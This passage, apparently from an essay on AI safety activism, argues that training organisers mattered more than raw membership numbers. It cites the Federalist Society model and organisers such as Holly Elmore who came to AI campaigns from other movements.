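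Whether early members would have become organisers therefore matters at least as much as how many there were. The Federalist Society, which Ras1513 held up as a model, prepared lawyers for government and the courts and never needed a mass membership. The AI safety community could have copied this model without giving up the quiet approach.

People mostly learn to run a protest or a local group by doing it, which is harder in private. But they can learn by working on other issues. Holly Elmore had been an animal welfare activist before she led PauseAI US, and climate activists helped to launch Irreplaceable. Organisers trained in other movements make up for a little of the experience lost in the years without AI campaigns.
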